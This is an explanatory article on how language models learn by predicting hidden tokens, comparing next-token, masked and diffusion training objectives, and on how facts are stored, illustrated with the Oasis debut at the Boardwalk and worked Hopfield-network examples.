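# How language models learn to predict missing tokens, and how they store and recall facts

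## Background: tokens, transformers and facts

A language model is a computer program that predicts missing text from the text it can see. Given the words "Oasis played their first gig at the", it returns a probability for every word that might come next. A model that has processed enough writing about British music may give a high probability to "Boardwalk", the Manchester club where the band made its debut in August 1991. The model learns this fact as a by-product of training, without an engineer entering it. During training, an automatic procedure hides parts of a huge collection of text, compares the model's predictions with the actual words, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its next predictions slightly better. Researchers have run experiments to study where among those numbers a fact is stored and why a model sometimes fails to recall a stored fact when asked, but they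 still disagree about the answers.

### Guessing hidden text

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon used text prediction to measure how predictable English is. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and the experimenter supplied the correct letter after each wrong guess. Before each guess, the subject could see all the preceding text. In a typical run, counting spaces as letters, the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters (69%) correctly. Errors were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could still continue in several ways.

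Shannon also varied how much text the subject could use. With no preceding letters known, the best guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time. The subject's first guess was right in 47 of 100 samples when three preceding letters were known, and in 80 of 100 when 100 were known. From such counts Shannon estimated the entropy of English, which is the average number of binary digits (bits) per letter that the most efficient code would need. The entropy would be 4.76 bits per letter if all 27 symbols were equally likely. Shannon estimated that it was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits with 100 letters of context.

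He also tried the game backwards, asking for the letter before a known stretch of text. This felt much harder, but the scores were only slightly lower, with 66 of 101 first guesses correct compared with 70 going forwards. In theory there should be no difference, because the entropy of a language is the same in both directions.

Shannon argued in the paper that if someone writes a dash for every letter the subject guessed correctly and copies out only the misses, the shortened record still contains all the information of the original, because an identical guesser could use it to restore the passage. The guesser has to fill in the dashes from stored knowledge, which for Shannon's subjects was their familiarity with the words, idioms and grammar of English.

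Two years later, Wilson Taylor's *Cloze Procedure* (1953) described a test of readability in which the experimenter deletes whole words from anywhere in a passage and readers try to restore them. The more words they get right, the more readable the passage counts as being. Taylor compared the results with those of two existing readability formulas. The name comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to complete a familiar but broken pattern, such as a circle with a piece missing. Unlike Shannon's subject, Taylor's readers can use the words after the gap as well as those before it.

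Matuschak, in his notes on "Cloze Procedure", quotes Taylor distinguishing his method from the sentence-completion questions of an ordinary exam. An examiner picks the blanks to test particular pieces of information, whereas cloze deletion is mechanical. In the Oasis sentence, it might remove "at", which any reader of English can restore, or "Boardwalk", which requires some knowledge of the band. Training a language model resembles the cloze test because the procedure hides words without regard to what they convey. Researchers who want to find out whether a model holds a given fact instead choose the blanks to test that fact, as an examiner would.

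### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Language models read and predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, but words in other languages break into more pieces. For example, in *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. "Boardwalk" may be one token in one model and two in another. The examples here treat it as one.

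A model's prediction is a probability distribution that assigns each token in its vocabulary a non-negative number, with all the numbers summing to one. In an illustration from Jurafsky and Martin, the context "So long and thanks for" yields 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the", with the rest spread over other words. To write text, a program repeatedly runs the model, picks a token according to these probabilities, and appends it to the context.

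Training needs a single number that expresses how bad a prediction was. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

loss = −log p(right token)

If the model gives "Boardwalk" a probability of 0.5, the loss with natural logarithms is 0.69. If it gives "Boardwalk" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.61. (In Shannon's unit, with logarithms to base 2, the two values are 1 bit and 6.64 bits.) The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss. The loss for a whole text is the average over its predictions, which for these two would be 2.65.

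"Right" here means only that the token appeared in the training text. If a journalist had mistakenly written that Oasis first played at the Haçienda, another Manchester club, "Haçienda" would be the right token for that sentence, and a model would get a lower loss by predicting it.

Training adjusts numbers called the model's parameters, or more loosely its weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. For each batch of text, the training procedure calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then makes that change. The procedure doesn't specifically target facts, but some hidden tokens are hard to predict without them, as Jurafsky and Martin show with "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A model can reliably give "Virginia" a high probability as the next word only if something in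 its weights connects the book with its writer.

### One pass through a transformer

The network that turns a context into a distribution is nearly always a transformer. In the 2025 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin call it the standard architecture for large language models. An example of a context is "Oasis played their first gig at the", which is seven tokens long.

The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) learned during training. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes a version in which the model then adds another vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. The resulting seven vectors, one per position, are the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later part of the network adds its output.

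The stream then passes through a stack of blocks, dozens of them in a large model. Each block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward layer"). *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the effect of one block on the vector h at a given position as a sum:

h after the block = h before the block + attention output + MLP output

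Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer consists of several parallel heads. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three weight matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "the", the head scores each position it may draw on by multiplying that position's key and the query at "the" entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function turns these scores into positive fractions that sum to one, and the head multiplies each position's value by its fraction and adds up the results. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains that queries and keys determine which positions contribute, while values determine what they contribute. Another matrix maps the sum back to the width of the stream. A head that gave nearly all its weight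 to "Oasis" would therefore copy something about the band into the vector at "the".

An MLP layer processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, usually to make it longer, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to restore the original length. Much of the research on stored facts treats these layers as a kind of memory.

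An MLP layer cannot move information between positions, so anything about "Oasis" that reaches the last position must have come through an attention layer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states more generally that the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of the network communicate.

After the last block, the model normalises the vector at the final position (rescales its entries to a standard spread) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts these scores into the probability distribution, which includes a probability for "Boardwalk".

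Because the final vector is a sum, each token's score is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows how to split the score into contributions from individual components. For example, if the normalisation is held fixed, one can calculate how much a particular MLP layer added to the score of "Boardwalk". This measures only the layer's direct effect on the score. A layer can also affect the score by changing what later layers receive, and measuring that indirect effect requires other methods.

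### Causal and bidirectional attention

In most of today's language models, an attention head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. A causal mask enforces this by setting the attention weight of every later position to zero. Without the mask, training on next-token prediction would be pointless, because the model could copy the right answer from the next position in the training text.

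The mask also makes training efficient because it lets the computer calculate the loss at all positions in parallel (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models*). If every word is one token, one pass over the nine words of "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club" gives eight predictions, from "played" given "Oasis" to "club" given the eight words before it.

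The drawback is that information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. Information from "Oasis" can reach the vector at "Boardwalk", but not the reverse, however many blocks the model has. If the sentence had begun with the club and ended with the band, information could move only from the club to the band.

With bidirectional attention, every position can draw on every other. BERT, which popularised masked-token prediction, uses this kind of attention. Its training procedure hides random tokens in a passage and scores the model on restoring them. If "Boardwalk" is hidden, the model can use "club" as well as "Oasis" to predict it, much as Taylor's readers could. Li and colleagues point out that BERT and its relatives are poorly suited to writing text from scratch. Masked diffusion models also use bidirectional attention, but they write by starting from hidden tokens and revealing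 them over several steps.

"Mask" has two meanings in this literature. A causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones but leaves all the tokens in the input. Masking a token means replacing it in the input with a placeholder.

### Facts as triples

Researchers who study factual knowledge in language models usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The Oasis sentence becomes (Oasis, first gig at, the Boardwalk club). This form is useful because researchers can test a model by giving it the subject and relation in words and checking whether it produces the object. The triple also separates the fact from any one wording, since "The Boardwalk hosted Oasis's first concert" expresses the same triple.

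The triple leaves out a good deal of information. It has no place for a date, for example, and the date of this debut is uncertain. Radio X, in *Liam Gallagher* (2020), gives 18 August 1991, while other accounts give 14 August. The missing date hardly matters for a debut, because later events don't change which gig came first. It matters more for (Oasis, drummer, Tony McCarroll), which was true until the band replaced him in 1995 and has been false since. Training text from both periods contains both answers, often with no indication of which period each applies to.

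Triples also lose qualifications. Mancunian Matters' *Oasis celebrate 30 years since debut Manchester gig* opens by announcing the anniversary of the band's first gig with Noel Gallagher. The next paragraph explains that this was the band's second gig, since Noel had only watched the one in August. Both took place at the Boardwalk, so confusing them doesn't change the object of a triple about the first gig's venue, but it would make a triple about its date wrong.

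Some relations have several correct objects. Oasis have had many members, so a test that accepts only "Liam Gallagher" would mark "Noel Gallagher" as an error. The number of answers can also depend on the direction of the question. "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" has one answer, but "Which band played at the Boardwalk?" has dozens, including Happy Mondays, the Charlatans and the Stone Roses.

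### Knowledge in the weights and information in the prompt

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. If the prompt is only "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and the model has no search tool, the name of the club has to come from the weights. The information a model can produce this way is its parametric knowledge. If the user pastes in the Radio X article before asking, attention layers can carry "Boardwalk" from the article to the position where the answer begins, and the model may answer correctly even if it never learned the fact in training. Search results work the same way, because the software adds them to the model's context.

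The weights stay the same across conversations until someone trains the model further, while the prompt affects only the output that follows it. A user who corrects a chatbot changes the context of that conversation but not the weights.

Distinguishing knowledge stored in a model's weights from information in its prompt takes some care. A model needs its weights even to find an answer in the prompt, because they contain what it has learned about English and how questions work. A prompt can also hint at the answer. Asking which Manchester club hosted the first Oasis gig narrows the possible answers considerably, and a multiple-choice list narrows them to a handful. A right answer to such a question is weaker evidence of parametric knowledge than a right answer to the same question without hints.

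The words a model produces also become part of its context. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability as the next word. Once the model has produced "Charles", that word makes "Darwin" likely to come next.

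## Next-token and masked-token training as one task: predicting hidden tokens from visible ones

Any procedure that trains a model to complete text has to settle which tokens to hide, which visible tokens the model can use for each prediction, and how much each prediction counts. Next-token and masked-token prediction settle these points differently but otherwise use the same loss. Israel, Grover and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Enabling Autoregressive Models to Fill In Masked Tokens*, write both as expected negative log probabilities. Their two formulas are special cases of

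loss = −E [ Σ wᵢ log p(xᵢ given Cᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a hidden token, Cᵢ is the visible text from which the model predicts it, and wᵢ is the weight of that prediction. The sum runs over the hidden tokens that count towards the loss. E is an average, which *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) splits into averages over the training texts, how much of a text the procedure destroys, and which parts it destroys.

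### What each objective hides

In next-token prediction, every token counts once (wᵢ = 1), and Cᵢ is all the tokens before it. Training in effect hides "Boardwalk" and everything after it, scores only the prediction of "Boardwalk", and does the same at every other position. Most papers call a model trained this way autoregressive.

The training procedure for BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, selects 15% of the tokens at random and scores the model's predictions only for those. It replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a mask token, replaces 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. If it selects "Boardwalk", the input usually has a mask token before "club", sometimes has an unrelated word there, and sometimes still has "Boardwalk". The right answer is always "Boardwalk". The developers added the last two cases because ordinary text contains no mask tokens,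 so a model trained to make predictions only at mask tokens would be badly prepared for later use. An unchanged token isn't hidden, so the general loss describes BERT only approximately.

The default training procedure for T5, a Google model from 2019, removes 15% of the tokens, in runs averaging three tokens, and replaces each run with one numbered marker. A second part of the network then predicts the missing runs from left to right. If "first gig" and "Boardwalk" are both missing, the network can use "first gig" as well as the visible words to predict "Boardwalk", because it has already been given the correct answer for the earlier gap.

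XLNet, also from 2019, draws a random order of the positions in a text and predicts each token from those that come earlier in that order. The tokens keep their true positions in the text. If the order begins "club", "Oasis", "Boardwalk", the model predicts "Boardwalk" from the other two. The developers scored only the last tokens of each order, because the first few have too little context for the model to learn much from predicting them.

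Fill-in-the-middle training keeps next-token prediction but rearranges the text. It cuts a text in two places, moves the middle piece to the end, and adds special tokens to mark the joins. For example, the model reads "Oasis played their first gig at the", then "club", and predicts "Boardwalk" last. Israel and colleagues point out that the gap must be one continuous stretch, whereas masked-token prediction can handle gaps anywhere.

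For each text, masked diffusion training draws a new masking rate r at random between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability r. It then scores the model's predictions of all the masked tokens, each with weight 1/r.

### Masked diffusion as a mixture of masked-token losses

The weight 1/r comes from treating generation as masking in reverse. The masking rate falls gradually from 1, where every token is hidden, to 0, where every token is visible. A token still masked at rate r must become visible before the rate reaches 0, and is equally likely to do so at any point along the way, so the chance that it appears in the next small step, of size dr, is dr/r.

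Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, derived the loss by comparing the model's unmasking step with the ideal one at every rate. Tokens that are already visible contribute nothing, because the model simply copies them. Each masked token contributes the negative log probability of the right answer, multiplied by its chance of appearing in that step. If L(r) is the masked-token loss at a fixed rate r, adding up the steps gives

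diffusion loss = ∫ (1/r) L(r) dr, from r = 0 to r = 1

This is a weighted mixture of masked-token losses, one for each masking rate. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the BERT loss averaged over all masking rates, but without the 80/10/10 rule, so every selected token becomes a mask token. The weights even out the contributions of the different rates. In a text of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.1 hides about ten tokens with a weight of 10 each, and a rate of 0.5 hides about fifty with a weight of 2 each, so the total weight is about 100 in both cases.

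### Three conditionals against twelve

To see what this variety of masks adds, we can treat the Oasis fact as a text of three units: the subject S ("Oasis"), the relation R ("played their first gig at") and the object O ("the Boardwalk"). Left-to-right training supervises three conditional probabilities: S given nothing, R given S, and O given S and R. The first requires a start-of-text token, so that the model has something to predict S from.

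A procedure that can hide any subset supervises every unit given any subset of the other two, which makes twelve:

| Predicted unit | Nothing visible | One unit visible | Two units visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | S | S given R; S given O | S given R and O |
| R | R | R given S; R given O | R given S and O |
| O | O | O given S; O given R | O given S and R |

In the masked diffusion loss for three units, the integral above gives a weight of 1/3 to each entry in the first and last columns and 1/6 to each of the six in the middle, for a total of 3. Left-to-right training has the same total but puts a weight of 1 on each of its three conditionals. O given S and R, which answers "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", therefore gets three times as much weight in left-to-right training as in masked diffusion. S given R and O, which answers "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?",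 gets 1/3 in masked diffusion and nothing in left-to-right training, a difference that matters for recalling facts in reverse.

BERT's procedure can also train all twelve, but very unevenly. If each unit has a 15% chance of being selected, then whenever O is hidden, S and R are both visible 72% of the time and both hidden only 2% of the time. In the limit, hiding exactly one unit at a time trains only the last column. Statisticians call this pseudo-likelihood, and researchers also use it to train attractor networks.

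The gap widens quickly with length. For the nine words of the full sentence, the counts are 9 and 2,304. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this variety is one reason masked diffusion models learn more from a small dataset, though it notes that not every masked version of a text carries a distinct signal. Training also samples only a tiny fraction of a long text's possible masks.

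### The best possible predictions, and whether they agree

For any one context, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose that three quarters of the texts containing "Oasis played their first gig at the" continue with "Boardwalk" and one quarter, wrongly, with "Haçienda". A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has an average loss of 0.56, the minimum for this context. A model that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 has an average loss of 0.79, because its higher loss on "Haçienda" outweighs its lower loss on "Boardwalk". Likewise, the ideal prediction for a masked token matches the frequency of each possible token given whatever is visible. Changing the loss weights doesn't move these targets, as long as the weights stay above zero, but it does change which errors a model of limited size will reduce at the expense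 of others.

Left-to-right conditionals always fit together. By the chain rule of probability, their product is the probability of the whole text:

p(S, R, O) = p(S) × p(R given S) × p(O given S and R)

Whatever numbers the model produces for the three factors, their products add up to 1 over all possible triples, so they define one joint distribution. That distribution also fixes the other nine conditionals, including S given R and O. Calculating that one exactly would require multiplying out the formula for every band in the model's vocabulary and comparing the results, which a single forward pass doesn't do.

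Masked conditionals are not guaranteed to be consistent with each other. For example, considering only the subject and the object, if a model gives "Oasis" a probability of 0.10 with nothing visible and "Boardwalk" 0.50 once "Oasis" is visible, the pair has a probability of 0.05. If the same model gives "Boardwalk" 0.02 with nothing visible and "Oasis" 0.50 once "Boardwalk" is visible, the pair has a probability of 0.01. The two results should be equal, but the loss scores each conditional separately and doesn't require them to agree. Three units can be predicted in six orders, so a model could give the same fact six different probabilities.

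With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match every frequency exactly, the contradictions would vanish, since all twelve conditionals would come from the same joint distribution. Trained models don't reach this limit. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of the same masked diffusion models in two ways. They first averaged it over random orders of revealing the tokens, then measured it when the next token revealed was always at the position where the model was most confident. The two losses would have been equal if the models' conditionals had agreed with one another, but the confidence-based order gave a lower loss. With that order, the models needed 12.8 times as much training compute as next-token models to reach the same loss, compared with 17.8 times under random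 orders.

### Where the two objectives differ in practice

Some theoretical work supports treating both objectives as the same task. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model can infer a rule from worked examples in its prompt. In its analysis, the objectives differ only in that next-token prediction uses the preceding examples, while masked-token prediction uses all the others. The upper limits on error shrink at the same rate for both. However, the analysis treats the examples as unordered and leaves out information about position. In ordinary sentences, order matters, as do several practical differences between the objectives.

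The most visible of these differences, between causal and bidirectional attention, is less basic than it looks. In *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models*, Karami and Ghodsi (2026) reordered each text so that the tokens the diffusion process masks last come first. Predicting a group of tokens then requires only the groups before it, so a model can perform masked diffusion with a suitable causal mask over the reordered text. Left-to-right prediction is the special case in which the text keeps its original order and each group contains one token.

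The methods differ more sharply in how many predictions they score per pass. In a text of 2,048 tokens, next-token training scores a prediction at nearly every position, BERT's procedure scores about 307, and masked diffusion averages about 1,024. Each pass through a masked diffusion model also covers only one masking rate, so evaluating the full loss for a text takes many passes. Karami and Ghodsi's rearrangement removes this disadvantage by computing all the conditional probabilities for one masking sequence at once.

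The masking rate also affects what a trained model can do. Israel and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT with 0.4 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 2.92 when 10% of a text was missing, 19.73 at 50%, and 1,468 at 90%. OLMo 1B, a next-token model, stayed at about 22 at all three rates because it uses only the text to the left. ModernBERT filled the gaps from left to right, so even at 90% it had at least as much text available as OLMo.

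Israel and colleagues suggest that ModernBERT fails on heavily masked text because its developers trained it at a fixed masking rate of 30%. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the comparison also includes SMDM, a masked diffusion model trained at all masking rates, and the upper bound on its perplexity rose from 14.44 to 1,391. The true values could be lower.

Finally, the two kinds of model generate text differently. A next-token model can store the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuse them for each new one. At each step, a masked diffusion model predicts all the tokens that are still masked and keeps the predictions it is most confident about. It can fill several positions in one step, but it chooses those tokens independently. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", which mixes words from "she sells" and "they sell". Some systems reduce such errors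 by re-masking doubtful tokens and predicting them again.

### Which objective gives better encoders

An encoder turns a text into vectors that other programs use for tasks such as classification or search. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters to find out which training objective suits this purpose. The models shared one architecture and processed the same English texts in the same order, by default for 42,000 steps, or about 100 billion tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them briefly on specific tasks) on twelve datasets, with six learning rates and five random seeds each.

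Masked-token training generally produced better encoders, with the clearest lead in classifying sentences and finding answers to questions within a passage. Next-token training did well at search and matched or beat masked-token training at labelling individual words. It also produced faster gains at first, leading in sentence classification and question answering for roughly the first 10,000 steps. No single masking rate between 20% and 50% was best for every task and model size.

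The strongest models used both objectives in sequence. For the same total number of steps, models that spent the first quarter on next-token prediction and the rest on masked-token prediction reliably beat models trained only on masked-token prediction. Further masked-token training also helped a finished next-token model more than a finished masked-token model. This suggests that much of what a model learns from one objective carries over to the other. Developers of diffusion models also rely on this overlap. Kuleshov and colleagues list NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion models, which started from the weights of existing next-token models.

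All the models used bidirectional attention during fine-tuning, so those trained only on next-token prediction had to adapt to a kind of attention they had never used. This setup makes sense for choosing an encoder, but the results don't isolate the effect of which tokens each training method hid.

### Repeated data and matched compute

For models that write text, most of the argument is about what happens when developers run out of new training data and have to repeat what they have. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 next-token models and 100 masked diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million distinct tokens, with up to 800 passes (epochs) over the same text. Both kinds of model used the same network apart from the attention mask. Repeated text was nearly as useful as new text for about 4 epochs in the next-token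 models and for up to 100 in the diffusion models.

On 100 million distinct tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. After a single epoch, at the model size that earlier research recommends for that much data, the diffusion model had a much higher loss than the next-token model, 10.65 compared with 7.07. The best diffusion model also did better on most downstream tests. For instance, it scored 68.7% on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, compared with 58.1% for the best next-token model.

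The diffusion model used more compute to reach its best point, because it made ten times as many passes over the training text. The researchers argue that extra compute would not have helped the next-token models, which were overfitting after about 50 epochs, meaning their loss on new text rose as they fitted the training text more closely. The compute diffusion needs to catch up also grows steeply with the amount of distinct text. In the researchers' fitted formula, it is proportional to the number of distinct tokens to the power 2.174, so doubling that number multiplies the compute by about 4.5.

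Others have found the same pattern. Ni and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens, including repeats, and varied the number of distinct tokens from 0.5 billion to 96 billion. Diffusion models overtook next-token models when distinct data was scarce, and a diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion distinct tokens roughly matched a next-token model trained on 1.5 billion. They acknowledge that diffusion models need more training compute to reach their potential. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) made a much smaller comparison, training both kinds of model on 50 million tokens of children's stories for 20,000 steps, or about 6.5 epochs. The next-token model was overfitting by step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at the end.

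Researchers disagree about the cause. Prabhudesai and colleagues credit the variety of prediction orders. When they trained next-token models on 16 different orderings of each text, the loss came close to that of diffusion models, but masking some of the input tokens didn't help. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, found that masking did help. They trained models of about 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 46.8% for an ordinary next-token model, 48.0% for a next-token model with randomly masked input, and 48.1% for a diffusion model. They varied the masking rate from text to text across the whole range, as in diffusion, which may explain part of the disagreement.

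Gao and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting, including dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. With dropout in the MLP layers, the next-token model reached 51.3%, well above the diffusion model. It reached 50.0% with stronger weight decay.

A replication by Xu, Wu and colleagues, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), supports the same conclusion. They trained models of 257 million parameters on 100 million distinct tokens. With the weight decay of 0.1 that Prabhudesai and colleagues had used, diffusion had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88 for next-token prediction. With much stronger weight decay for both, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for next-token prediction. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the two methods were roughly tied, as they were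 at 140 and 664 million parameters. Most of diffusion's reported advantage on repeated data therefore seems to come from comparing it with next-token models that had too little protection against overfitting.

Masking still helped. Xu and colleagues trained next-token models with strong weight decay and added a second training objective on randomly masked copies of the same texts. This lowered the loss at every model size they tried, from 3.347 to 3.317 for the largest. They estimate that the gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text.

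Wang and colleagues matched compute by training about 1,700 models at fixed budgets. The multiple was 12.8 for standard masked diffusion. They also tested versions that divide a text into short blocks, write the blocks from left to right, and use masked diffusion only within each block. Combined with a more efficient architecture, blocks of 32 tokens reduced the multiple to 7.8, and blocks of 4 to 3.0. Much of this reduction comes from moving back towards next-token prediction, since a model with blocks of one token would make the same predictions as a next-token model.

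The best mixture of next-token and masked-token training seems to depend on how often the data repeats. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) trained single models on both losses at once and varied the proportions. The best model for a single pass over the data used next-token prediction for 98.4% of its training. The best share of next-token prediction was 75% with 32 repetitions and 12.5% with 128.

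## Recovering a whole from a part: associative memory

An associative memory returns a stored item when given part of it or something linked to it, instead of looking it up by a numbered address as ordinary computer memory does. Researchers have built such memories from artificial neurons since about 1960. The same mathematics describes parts of a transformer and some of what happens when a model trains on hidden tokens.

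### Two kinds of associative memory

An autoassociative memory restores a damaged copy of something it has stored, such as a photograph with one corner missing. A heteroassociative memory links pairs of items. Given one item in a pair, the key, it returns the other, the value. The two need not look alike, so the key could be a person's name and the value their phone number.

Masked-token prediction resembles autoassociative memory. If "Boardwalk" is missing from the Oasis sentence, the model has to restore the sentence from the words that remain. The gap can fall anywhere, so any part of the sentence can serve as a cue for any other part. Next-token prediction is closer to heteroassociative memory, because word order fixes the context as the key and the next token as the value.

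The match is only approximate in both cases. A next-token model can restore a whole text from its opening words by generating one token at a time. When training masks only "Boardwalk", the visible words act as a key and the hidden word as its value.

### A Hopfield network by hand

The best-known autoassociative memory is the network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (Tyulmankov, 2024) explains how it works. Each neuron has a state of 1 or −1, and a weight connects each pair of neurons. To update a neuron, the network multiplies every other neuron's state by the weight connecting the two and adds up the products. The neuron's state becomes 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

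Hebb's rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, sets the weights. To find the weight between two neurons, the rule multiplies their states in each stored pattern and adds up the products. The usual formula also divides by the number of neurons, which doesn't change any signs. The weight is positive if the two neurons mostly agree across the patterns and negative if they mostly differ. Each neuron's weight to itself is set to zero, so that no neuron simply preserves its own state.

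Take a network of four neurons that stores two patterns:

A = (1, 1, −1, −1)

B = (1, −1, 1, −1)

Neurons 1 and 2 agree in A and differ in B, so their weight is 1 − 1 = 0. Neurons 1 and 4 differ in both patterns, so their weight is −1 − 1 = −2. The full set of weights is:

| | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 | From neuron 3 | From neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| To neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
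| To neuron 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| To neuron 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blanking the first entry of A gives (0, 1, −1, −1). If we update neuron 1 first, its sum is 0 × 1 + 0 × (−1) + (−2) × (−1) = 2, which is positive, so the neuron becomes 1 and the network has recovered A. Further updates change nothing, because the sums for neurons 2, 3 and 4 are 2, −2 and −2, which have the same signs as their current states. A state that no update changes is called a fixed point, or attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin of attraction.

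The order of updates matters here because neuron 4 has a non-zero weight only with neuron 1. Updating neuron 4 while neuron 1 is still blank would give a sum of zero, and the rule doesn't define an update for that case.

Hopfield's analysis assigns every state x an energy, which *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) writes as

E = −½ xᵀWx

where W is the table of weights. Restoring the blank entry lowers the energy from −2 to −4. When the weights are the same in both directions, as they are here, updating one neuron at a time never raises the energy, so the network must eventually settle.

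The network may settle in the wrong state. These weights record only that neurons 1 and 4 differ and that neurons 2 and 3 differ. Four states meet both conditions: A, B and their negatives, (−1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1). The negatives were never stored, and unintended attractors like these are called spurious patterns. If the first entry of A is flipped to −1 instead of blanked, updating neuron 1 first restores A, but updating neuron 4 first leads to the negative of B. A cue can also be too weak to identify a single stored pattern. If neurons 2 and 3 are both blank, the remaining entries fit A and B equally well.

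### Keys, values and interference

A heteroassociative memory can be even simpler. To store pairs of a key k and a value v, add up one matrix per pair:

W = Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a table containing every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. To look up key j, multiply it by W:

W kⱼ = vⱼ (kⱼ · kⱼ) + Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ), with the sum over all i other than j

The dot between two keys means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. If every key has length 1, the first term equals the value paired with key j. The second term is interference from all the other pairs. It is zero if the keys are at right angles, and grows as they become more alike.

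Suppose the key for "Oasis, first gig at" is (1, 0) and its value is a vector for "Boardwalk". A second band's key is (0.6, 0.8) and its value is a vector for "Haçienda". Looking up Oasis returns the Boardwalk vector plus 0.6 times the Haçienda vector, so "Boardwalk" is still the closest match if the two value vectors are at right angles and equally long. But if three bands whose keys had the same 0.6 similarity to the Oasis key all made their debuts at the Haçienda, the interference would be 1.8 times the Haçienda vector, and the memory would return the wrong venue.

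A Hopfield network is a linear memory in which each pattern is both key and value, except that the diagonal of the weight matrix is set to zero and each neuron's summed input is reduced to its sign. Interference between patterns therefore limits how much it can store. For P random patterns in a large network of N neurons, the correct pattern contributes a signal of about 1 at each neuron (after dividing by N), and the others contribute noise of typical size √(P/N). When P is 0.138N, the noise is about 0.37, enough to flip the sign of roughly one neuron in 280 on the first update. Each wrong neuron then adds noise to the next update.

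The physicist Daniel Amit and colleagues proved in 1985 that this value, 0.138 patterns per neuron, is the limit. Tyulmankov reports that fewer than 1.5% of a retrieved pattern's entries are wrong on average below the limit. Above it, errors build up until the network can no longer retrieve the patterns. A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore store about 138 random patterns with a few errors. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) quotes a bound for storing patterns without any errors, which gives about 36 patterns for a network of that size. The four-neuron example has a much higher load, 0.5 patterns per neuron, but A and B don't interfere because they are at right angles.

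The limit of 0.138 applies to random patterns and Hebb's rule, and other rules can store more. The pseudo-inverse rule corrects for the overlap between patterns and can store up to N of them without error, as long as none is a combination of the others. If the weights between two neurons may differ in each direction, the limit for random patterns is 2N, but the basins of attraction shrink to nothing as the network approaches it, so at the limit the network can hold its patterns but can't repair damaged ones.

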